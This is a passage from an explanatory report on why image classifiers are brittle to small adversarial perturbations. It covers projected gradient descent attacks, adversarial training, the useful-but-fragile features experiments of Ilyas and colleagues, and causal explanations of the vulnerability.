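# Why machine-learning models are brittle to adversarial inputs, and why different models share the same weaknesses

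## What adversarial brittleness is and what needs explaining

Adversarial brittleness is the tendency of a trained machine-learning model to fail on inputs that someone has slightly altered to make it fail. The usual example is an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes. After an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly labeled dog photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, the classifier labels it a truck, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a change made to fool one network often fools another.

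These failures also occur outside benchmark images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes, stop signs that a vision system took for speed-limit signs, and people whom a security system misidentified because of their glasses. Current networks are still vulnerable. According to *DIGN* (2026), a paper on a new defence, larger models and more training data can improve robustness, but the data and computing required keep growing.

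People often make three claims about the cause: that models are brittle because they learn statistical associations, that they are brittle because they have more parameters than the data require, and that different models share weaknesses because they share training data. Testing these claims requires defining some terms.

### How a classifier learns

In supervised classification, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns this list into a probability for each class. Its output depends on its parameters $\theta$, which are adjustable numbers. A modern network has millions of them.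 A loss function $L$ measures how wrong an answer is. The less probability the model gives to the correct label, the higher the loss.

Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss on them would change with each parameter, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the goal is a low probability of error on new images from the same source, for which training error is only a stand-in. Researchers estimate this probability using test images kept out of training. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images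 it gets right.

This objective does not refer to an attacker or to how the model behaves on images close to the training images. It also does not distinguish between kinds of evidence, so if a faint texture happens to accompany the label "frog", using it lowers the loss just as using the frog's shape does. This is associative learning, in which the model learns which input patterns go with which labels without learning what causes what.

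Modern networks also have a great deal of spare capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.8% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training set and 85.8% on the test set. A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, including wrong ones.

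A great many parameter settings of such a model fit the training data perfectly but disagree on other inputs. Which setting training produces depends on the algorithm, whose tendency towards one kind of solution is called its implicit bias. For example, in linear regression with at least as many features as examples, stochastic gradient descent converges to the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore doesn't determine the model's outputs on inputs a short distance away, which are the inputs an attacker uses.

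### How an attack works

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$. An adversarial example is a second image

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

to which the model gives some label other than $y$, while a person still sees the original class. The vector $\delta$ is the perturbation. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make, and it means little without the norm $\|\cdot\|$ that measures the change. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, with a budget of 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by eight steps, about 3% of the range. The other common choice is the $L_2$ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of $\delta$.

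A norm only crudely approximates human perception. Sliding a whole photograph one pixel to the left would mislead no one, but it falls outside the budget because it changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. The definition covers one family of harmless changes that is easy to state and to search.

The standard way to search it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training computes how the loss changes with the parameters and moves the parameters to lower it. PGD holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels to raise it:

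$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is too far from the original image back to the edge of the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used typical settings: a random starting point within the budget, 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ each, and three restarts. The attack counted as successful if any restart worked. This version is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack changes the pixels to lower the loss for one wrong label chosen in advance.

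Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Strictly, it should be the share for which no successful perturbation exists, but nobody can check every perturbation within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a measured figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may exist.

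The most direct defence is to put the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the loss on the worst version of it within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and gradient descent on the attacked images then seeks the outer minimum. This requires computing a new attack on every image in every pass through the data.

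### The size of the effect

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image model, on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once adversarially. Both runs used the same optimiser settings and 200 passes through the data. The adversarial training used a 7-step PGD attack at 8/255. They then attacked both models with 100 steps of targeted PGD.

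| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | at 8/255 | at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (8/255) | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so 0.7% is far below chance. The standard model already falls below chance at 3/255, roughly 1% of the pixel range. Salvatore and colleagues measured the same drop in a different network using AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. That network's accuracy was 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack at 8/255.

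The 61.6% figure probably overstates robustness, because a targeted attack has to reach one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can settle for the nearest one. The figure is therefore not comparable with AutoAttack leaderboard scores, but the gap between it and 0.7% is far too large for this to matter.

### What an explanation has to cover

Any account of brittleness has to explain why such small changes are enough to cause errors, and it has to be consistent with the fact that random changes of the same size mostly do nothing. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

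Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to change a model's answer. They assumed that the decision boundary, the surface where the answer switches from one class to another, is nearly flat close to the image. The adversarial perturbation takes the shortest path to the boundary, which is perpendicular to it. A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions runs almost entirely parallel to the boundary, with only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length going towards it. Random noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, in the $L_2$ norm, to cross the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, that is a factor of about 55. The proof requires a boundary that curves little, and its predictions matched the deep networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested. Franceschi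 (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can change an image only within a random 1% of the dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see. That makes it hard to think of adversarial examples as rare accidents. But the $\sqrt{d}$ factor explains only how much larger a random perturbation must be than a chosen one. It would also hold for a model whose decision boundaries were far from its inputs, so it doesn't explain why the boundaries are so close.

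Adversarial examples can also transfer, meaning that an example made on one model (the source) fools another (the target). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) described it as already known that one example often fools classifiers with different architectures, or classifiers trained on different subsets of the data. There would be no reason for an accident in one network's parameters to reappear in another, so the examples that transfer must be caused by something the models have in common.

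Finally, adversarial training only partly helps. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network still fails on 38% of images at the perturbation budget it was trained for, and it loses about six points of clean accuracy. The protection also weakens when perturbations exceed the training budget. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, against perturbations of up to 0.1 of the pixel range. It kept 73.0% accuracy under attack at that budget, but only 8.4% when the budget doubled. A second network, trained at 0.2, kept 68.2% accuracy under attack at 0.2. A person who recognises a faintly altered coat can still recognise it when the alteration is slightly stronger, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision" after a decade of work.

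### What it would take for each claim to be true

"Brittleness follows from X" can mean several things. If X is a sufficient cause, every model with X is brittle, and one robust model with X refutes the claim. If X is a necessary cause, every brittle model has X, and one brittle model without X refutes the claim. If X is merely a contributor, changing X alone changes robust accuracy, which only a controlled comparison can show. Brittleness comes in degrees, so testing any of these claims requires a perturbation budget and a threshold for calling a model brittle.

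Zhang and colleagues examined whether regularisation, the family of techniques meant to stop a model from fitting noise, explains why networks perform well on new data. Networks still did well on test images without these techniques, and several could fit random labels even with them. Regularisation improved performance on new data somewhat, but was "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for it. Much of the dispute over adversarial examples comes from presenting evidence that a factor contributes to them as evidence that it is sufficient to cause them.

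**Association.** Vassilev and colleagues make a version of this claim when they write that attacks exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". If association is a sufficient cause, any model that learns only which patterns go with which labels will be brittle, whatever its size or training method. Adversarial training is a problem for that reading, because it still fits labels to images and supplies no causal information, yet it raises robust accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6%. A defender can answer that the remaining 38% is due to association, or can restrict the claim to standard training. If association is a necessary cause, a model that had learned the causes behind the labels would not be brittle. Association is a contributing cause if adding causal knowledge, with all else equal, makes a model harder to fool.

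**Overparameterisation.** Parameter count alone cannot be sufficient for the collapse to 0.7%, because Crawford and colleagues' two networks have the same architecture and so the same number of parameters. A defensible version of the claim has to be that surplus parameters and standard training together produce brittleness, which leaves much of the explanation to implicit bias. Surplus parameters are not necessary for brittleness either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* noted that linear classifiers have the same problem, and one that Szegedy and colleagues attacked got 6.7% of its own training digits wrong, so it was brittle despite having far too little capacity to fit arbitrary labels. It remains open whether extra parameters make brittleness worse, make it better, or do either depending on how the model is trained.

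**Shared data.** The claim that shared data causes transfer could be true even if both of the other claims were false. If shared data is sufficient, two models trained on the same data will fail on the same altered inputs however different their designs. If it is necessary, models trained on unrelated data will not. "The same data" can mean the same images or different images from the same source. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks trained on separate halves of one dataset, so identical images are not necessary, but a common source might still be.

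## The view that models learn real but fragile patterns

The best-known statement of this view is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Standard training does not distinguish between kinds of evidence, so a network may recognise cats partly by a faint arrangement of pixel values that no person can see. If a small change to the pixels can reverse that arrangement, an attacker can give a photograph of a cat the arrangement typical of dogs without visibly changing it. The classifier then labels the photograph "dog" because of evidence that works well on ordinary photographs. This account also offers a reason for transfer, since two networks trained on separate samples from the same source would tend to learn the same arrangements, and an attack on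 one would then often work on the other.

The rival view treats adversarial examples as bugs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics by the same six researchers, explains how the two views differ. If adversarial examples are bugs, a model is over-sensitive to meaningless directions, and better training might remove that sensitivity with no downside. If they come from useful features, the model needs those same directions to classify ordinary images, and ignoring them would lose information.

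### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise a feature could look better just because its numbers were larger.

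A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so its average measures how closely the feature tracks the label. An average of 1 would mean perfect agreement. A feature that tracks the label in reverse is also useful once its sign is flipped.

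A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still tracks the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum gives the value under the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so it points towards the wrong class.

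The classifier in this framework adds up features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is the negative of the average agreement between total and label, which splits into separate terms:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)].$$

Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$. The loss does not include the worst-case average, so two equally useful features have the same effect on it even if only one survives an attack. Losses used in practice are more complicated and also depend on how much features overlap, but they are still averages over unaltered images. Under adversarial training, by contrast, putting weight on a non-robust feature tends to raise the loss.

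### An example with two features

Suppose the two classes are equally common and each image is summarized by two measurements, A and B, with independent noise. A averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. B averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B's signal is ten times smaller than A's, but its noise is twenty times smaller, so B predicts the class better.

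The best linear rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and $0.1/0.0025 = 40$ for B, so the score is $A + 40B$. In the positive class, the score has a mean of $1 + 4 = 5$ and a variance of $1 + 1600 \times 0.0025 = 5$. The rule is right when the score has the correct sign, so its accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5}) \approx 98.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

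Now an attacker can move each measurement by up to 0.2. Lowering both by the full amount takes $0.2 + 40 \times 0.2 = 8.2$ off the score. The average score in the positive class falls from 5 to $-3.2$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3.2/\sqrt{5})$, about 8%. Almost all the reduction comes from B. A rule that used A alone would have an accuracy of $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$ without an attack and $\Phi(0.8) \approx 79\%$ with one.

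By these definitions, A is a robust feature and B is a useful but non-robust one. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that for a linear feature, the worst-case average equals the usefulness minus $\varepsilon$ times a non-robustness term, which is the most that the rescaled feature can change per unit of budget. After rescaling, A has a usefulness of 0.71, and the attack reduces this by 0.14 to 0.57. B has a usefulness of 0.89, and the attack reduces this by 1.79 to $-0.89$. A linear rule designed for this attacker would give B no weight, which would lower clean accuracy from 98.7% to 84%. According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy for the same reason.

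Real photographs have no ready-made measurement like B, so Goh looked for one in the CIFAR-10 task of telling trucks from frogs by splitting the images into simple component patterns. The finer-grained patterns were less robust but also less useful, so none of them behaved like B. But adding up many of these weak, fragile patterns, each with the sign that agrees with the label, produced a single feature that was both useful and fragile.

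Goh also found a gap in the definition. If a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile one that predicts nothing, the mixture can count as useful and non-robust, even though an attacker can reverse only the part that carries no information. The definition therefore does not guarantee that the fragile part of a non-robust feature is the part that predicts the label, and evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

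### Three altered training sets

Because nobody can list a deep network's features and delete the fragile ones, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images instead. They trained new networks on these images in the standard way and tested them on the original, unaltered test images. They used the ResNet-50 architecture and the $L_2$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

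**The robustified set** is supposed to contain only features that survive an attack. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially. The second-to-last layer of such a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the last layer computes the answer from weighted sums of these numbers, so they are the features that the network uses. For each training image $x$, the researchers then picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, into an image $x_r$ that minimises

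$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The researchers stored $x_r$ with the label of $x$. The random starting image has its own fragile patterns, but they picked it without regard to the label, so those patterns don't correlate with the label assigned to it. The method assumes that the descent does not change any feature that the robust network ignores.

As a control, they built a second set in the same way but took $g$ from a network with standard training.

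| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at $L_2$ 0.25 | at $L_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control set rules out that rebuilding images makes a network robust regardless of which features they contain. Ilyas and colleagues also got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied $g$, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not lower the 48.2% figure.

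The network trained on the robustified set still classified nearly half of the attacked images correctly, which suggests that association is not enough to cause brittleness even under standard training, at least for small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues conclude the same about overparameterisation and other standard ingredients of training, none of which leads to vulnerability on every dataset. But adversarial training had to select the features first, and much of the robustness did not carry over to the new network. Part of the loss comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary photographs, since at a budget of 0.25 the same network scored 62.5% on test images rebuilt by the same procedure. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction and attacked in the $L_\infty$ norm, accuracy was only 2.0% at a budget of 8/255.

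**The random-label set** isolates the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training image a random target label, then altered the image with 100 steps of targeted PGD to make a network with standard training classify it as the target. They stored the altered image under the target label. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "truck", and about nine in ten of the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained from scratch on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

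To score 63.3%, the new network must have learned something from the perturbed images that also helps it classify unperturbed ones. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which predict nothing about ordinary photographs, and it should have scored close to 10%.

Drawing the labels at random makes dog shapes equally common under every label, but it doesn't fully control for visible content, because the attack can also shift robust features slightly toward the assigned label. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature worth $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, which an attacker can move by 0.1. Among the images labelled "cat", half are real cats at $1.1$ and half are dogs at $-0.9$, so the feature averages $+0.1$. Among those labelled "dog", it averages $-0.1$. A network could learn from this small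 difference that positive values mean "cat", and would then classify real cats and dogs correctly using a robust feature.

In the shifted-label set, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat photograph is labelled "deer" and every dog photograph "frog". The perturbation adds the fragile features of the new label, as before, but the visible content now also predicts the label perfectly. A network that learned the shapes would therefore call every cat in the test set a deer. Leakage of the new label's visible features could not correct this, because a perturbation of 0.1 is too small to reverse a feature worth 1.

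A network trained on the shifted-label set gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. It gave the shifted label, which it would have learned from the visible content, to only 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues also built the set using an adversarially trained network, whose features a small perturbation can hardly reverse. A new network trained on that version gave the correct label to 5.8% of test photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%. So a network will learn the visible rule when the images contain no useful fragile features, but it relies mostly on those features when they are present.

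This experiment also deals with the gap Goh found in the definition. In a mixture of a robust, predictive part and a fragile, useless part, the attack would reverse only the useless part. The predictive part would stay tied to the wrong label, so a network that learned the mixture would do badly on ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
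|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes that make up Restricted ImageNet's nine broad ones, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score about 58% if the test images are spread evenly over the original classes. Neither altered training set would teach a network to do that, since one spreads its labels evenly and the other labels dogs as a different class, but 64.4% is still less impressive than it looks beside a guessing rate of one in nine. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret. They also hold up on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, where the networks scored 55% after training on random labels and 44% after training on shifted ones.

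The random-label result extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure on five sets of medical images. The networks beat guessing on all five, with 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where it would give 50%. To measure what networks gain from fragile features, they also compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one. On the tissue slides, the standard network reached 88.6% and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. On test images damaged by blurring, added noise and similar changes, the standard network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%. Mouton and colleagues attribute both differences to fragile features, which is plausible, though adversarial training may also change a network in other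 ways.

### Two classes with bell-shaped distributions

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each class is a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The classes have means $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The learner estimates a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. When the measurements are independent, this is the rule from the earlier example, which weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance.

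In this model, vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between two measures of distance. The Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the data, measures a step in standard deviations, while the attacker's budget limits its plain length. A step of 0.2 uses the same amount of the budget in any direction, but in the earlier example it covers 0.2 standard deviations along A and four along B, which is the whole distance between the two class means.

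Ilyas and colleagues put a number on the mismatch by letting the attacker make changes of any size at a price, which a constant $C$ sets. If $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are the variances of the data along its main axes, and $C$ is large enough that the attacker's gain stays finite, the attack adds

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

to the loss. For a fixed total variance this is smallest when all the $v_i$ are equal, in which case the data's measure and the attacker's agree up to scale. The variances in the example are 1 and 0.0025. With $C = 500$ the extra loss is about 24, nearly all of it from B, and if both directions had the average variance it would be 0.016. The loss here measures how well the fitted distribution describes the data, which is why the class means do not appear in the formula. It is not an error rate.

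The same model shows what adversarial training does. The learner still finds the true means, but for small budgets it settles on the covariance

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ tends to grow with the budget. In effect, the learner treats each direction as noisier than it is, and exaggerates most where the noise is smallest. Setting $1/\lambda$ to 0.04 in the example raises A's variance from 1 to 1.08 and B's from 0.0025 to 0.051. B's weight falls from 40 times A's to about twice A's. The resulting rule scores about 89% without an attack and 72% when each measurement may move by 0.2, so it keeps some of B's information and pays for it with some vulnerability.

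The model also offers an explanation for an earlier observation, that the gradients of adversarially trained networks with respect to the pixels tend to look like recognisable parts of the object, while those of standard networks look like noise. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the robust rule is closer to the line between the class means than the gradient of the standard rule, at an angle of 59 degrees rather than 83. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for the worst case over all positions of the means.

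This does not mean that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet standard training finds a different one that is accurate but fragile. A model can come to rely on a useful but fragile feature even when it could classify accurately without it.

### The limits of the claim

The paper's title is more sweeping than its argument. Ilyas and colleagues note that vulnerability may also have other sources, and that the researcher Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples are bugs, and add that earlier theoretical work had traced others to overfitting on small samples and to high dimension. On their account, adversarial examples can arise without fragile features, but fixing every bug would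 still leave models vulnerable for as long as they use those features.

They also don't claim that the dataset is the only cause. A dataset may contain useful but fragile patterns that some models don't learn, and perhaps only some architectures can learn them. This leaves open why models trained in the standard way so reliably learn these patterns when a robust alternative exists.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analyze a simple case, a two-layer network trained on artificial images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern that a small perturbation cannot hide, and many contain a weak pattern that it can hide. The network can fit the training data using either pattern. Li and Li prove that standard training leads it to rely on the weak pattern, and adversarial training leads it to rely on the strong one.

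Standard training favors the fragile pattern because the network learns it faster early on. The network's weight on each pattern grows at a rate that depends on the cube of the pattern's strength, summed over the patches that contain it. In one simulation, a single patch has the robust pattern at strength 2 and fifteen patches have the fragile pattern at strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The network therefore learns the fragile pattern first and soon classifies the training images correctly, which leaves little loss to drive learning of the robust pattern. Adversarial training starts the same way, but once the network depends on the fragile pattern, the attack cancels it. The weight on the robust pattern then catches up, after about 150 passes through the data in the simulation.

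Li and Li found the same preferences in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images. But their proof assumes that there are enough fragile patterns to outweigh the strength of the robust ones. If the robust patch had a strength of 3, the sums would be 27 and 15, and the same reasoning would favour the robust pattern.

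## The view that the fault lies in learning associations instead of causes

Li and Li's network could have used either of two patterns, and it relied on the one it learned faster. Supporters of the causal view think such a learner doesn't distinguish, as people easily do, between what makes something a dog and what merely tends to accompany dogs. They argue that a model that learned what causes what would be much harder to fool.

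### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Standard training fits $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $Y$ given an input $X$. This gives the model no reason to prefer a cause of the label to something that merely accompanies it.
2. Whatever merely accompanies an object can change while the object stays the same.
3. An attacker can make changes of this kind.

It follows that an attacker can change the model's answer without changing the correct one.

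The first premise draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. Pearl writes $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ for the probability of $Y$ after someone forces $X$ to take the value $x$. Suppose storms follow 20% of days, and a barometer reads low on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. A low reading then raises the probability of a storm to $0.18/0.26$, or 69%. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the probability stays at 20%. Records of readings and storms cannot show which number applies to a forced needle, because a world in which needles caused storms could produce the same records. Richens and Everitt (2024) make the same point about classifiers in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Even a learner that knows exactly how often each input occurs with each label cannot, in general, tell which causes the other.

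Failures that involve no attacker support the second premise. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, point to models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on markers specific to particular hospitals and did badly at new ones. Robert Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning. A shortcut works on test data from the same source as the training data, so clean accuracy does not reveal it. Many researchers who study distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it meets later, regard adversarial examples as the worst case of the same problem, because an attacker looks for the shift that does the most damage.

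But the premises don't yet explain adversarial examples. A classifier that recognises cows by the pasture behind them will fail on a cow at the beach, yet turning a pasture into a beach means changing pixels by far more than 8/255 each. The explanation also requires a correlate that a tiny change can reverse.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A pattern can predict the label, survive a small perturbation, be visible to people, and affect the label that a person would give. These properties come apart:

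| Pattern | Predicts the label | Survives a small perturbation | Visible to people | Changing it changes a person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of a cow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pasture behind the cow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A faint hairline fracture on an X-ray | Yes | No | To a trained eye | Yes |
| The fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

The pasture is a spurious pattern, meaning that it occurs with the label but isn't part of what the label describes, yet it is robust. The fracture is what the radiologist is looking for, but it isn't robust if it is only a few grey levels darker than the bone around it, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could erase it.

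Much of the literature merges two or more of the columns. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) uses "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, whereas this report uses it only to mean that an attacker can reverse the feature. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) offers spurious correlations as an explanation of why some features are useful but not robust. But the pasture example shows that a spurious correlation need not be fragile, so spuriousness cannot be the whole explanation.

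### What causes what in a photograph

It is unclear what makes a pixel pattern "non-causal". Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the researchers behind *CausalAdv*, distinguishes causal from anticausal learning. Predicting a harvest from rainfall is causal, because the input produces the thing predicted. Predicting a disease from its symptoms is anticausal, because the thing predicted produces the input. Recognising a cow in a photograph is also anticausal, because the cow causes the pixels and changing the pixels doesn't change the animal. In this sense, neither the cow's outline in the photograph nor a faint texture is a cause of the label.

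Researchers disagree about which way the causal arrow between image and label should point. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples it runs from label to features, while *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) draws it from image to label and treats that causal relation as what a robust model should learn. Both can be right if by "label" the first means the animal's species, which is a cause of the photograph, and the second means the word an annotator typed after looking at the photograph, which is an effect of it.

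Under the second meaning, experiments can test whether changing a pattern changes the label a person gives. Changing a cow's outline enough would change the label, but changing the pasture would not. An adversarial perturbation would not change it either, but only because adversarial perturbations are defined as ones that leave a person's label unchanged. "Adversarial examples exploit patterns that do not affect human judgement" is therefore true of every adversarial example, whatever made the model vulnerable. The causal view explains the vulnerability only if it makes a further prediction, such as that a model taught to rely on the patterns people use will be harder to fool.

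Zhang, Gong and colleagues give the most explicit version of the causal story. In their diagram, an image has two independent sources: content, which also determines the label, and style, which covers everything else. Although independent, the two become linked once the image is known. If a photograph of a cat is dark, then either the cat is dark or the light was poor, so learning that the light was good makes a dark cat more likely. A network can therefore use style as evidence about the label. They write the prediction as

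$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X, s),$$

where $s$ is a style. An imperceptible attack, they argue, can hardly alter the style itself, so it must alter the second factor, the association between style and label. They conclude that the origin of adversarial vulnerability is networks' excessive focus on that association.

The diagram does not fit the patterns it is meant to explain. If style and content are independent, style alone cannot predict the label, so any image pattern that predicts the label must contain some information about the content. Under the diagram's assumptions, this includes the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues, which predict the labels of ordinary photographs. The pasture background is not independent of the content either, because cows and pastures occur together.

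### Does robustness require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt prove a general link between robustness and causal knowledge. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility. Its regret $\delta$ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant.

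Now suppose that an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. The theorem states that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind covered, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model $P'$ of everything that affects the utility, with

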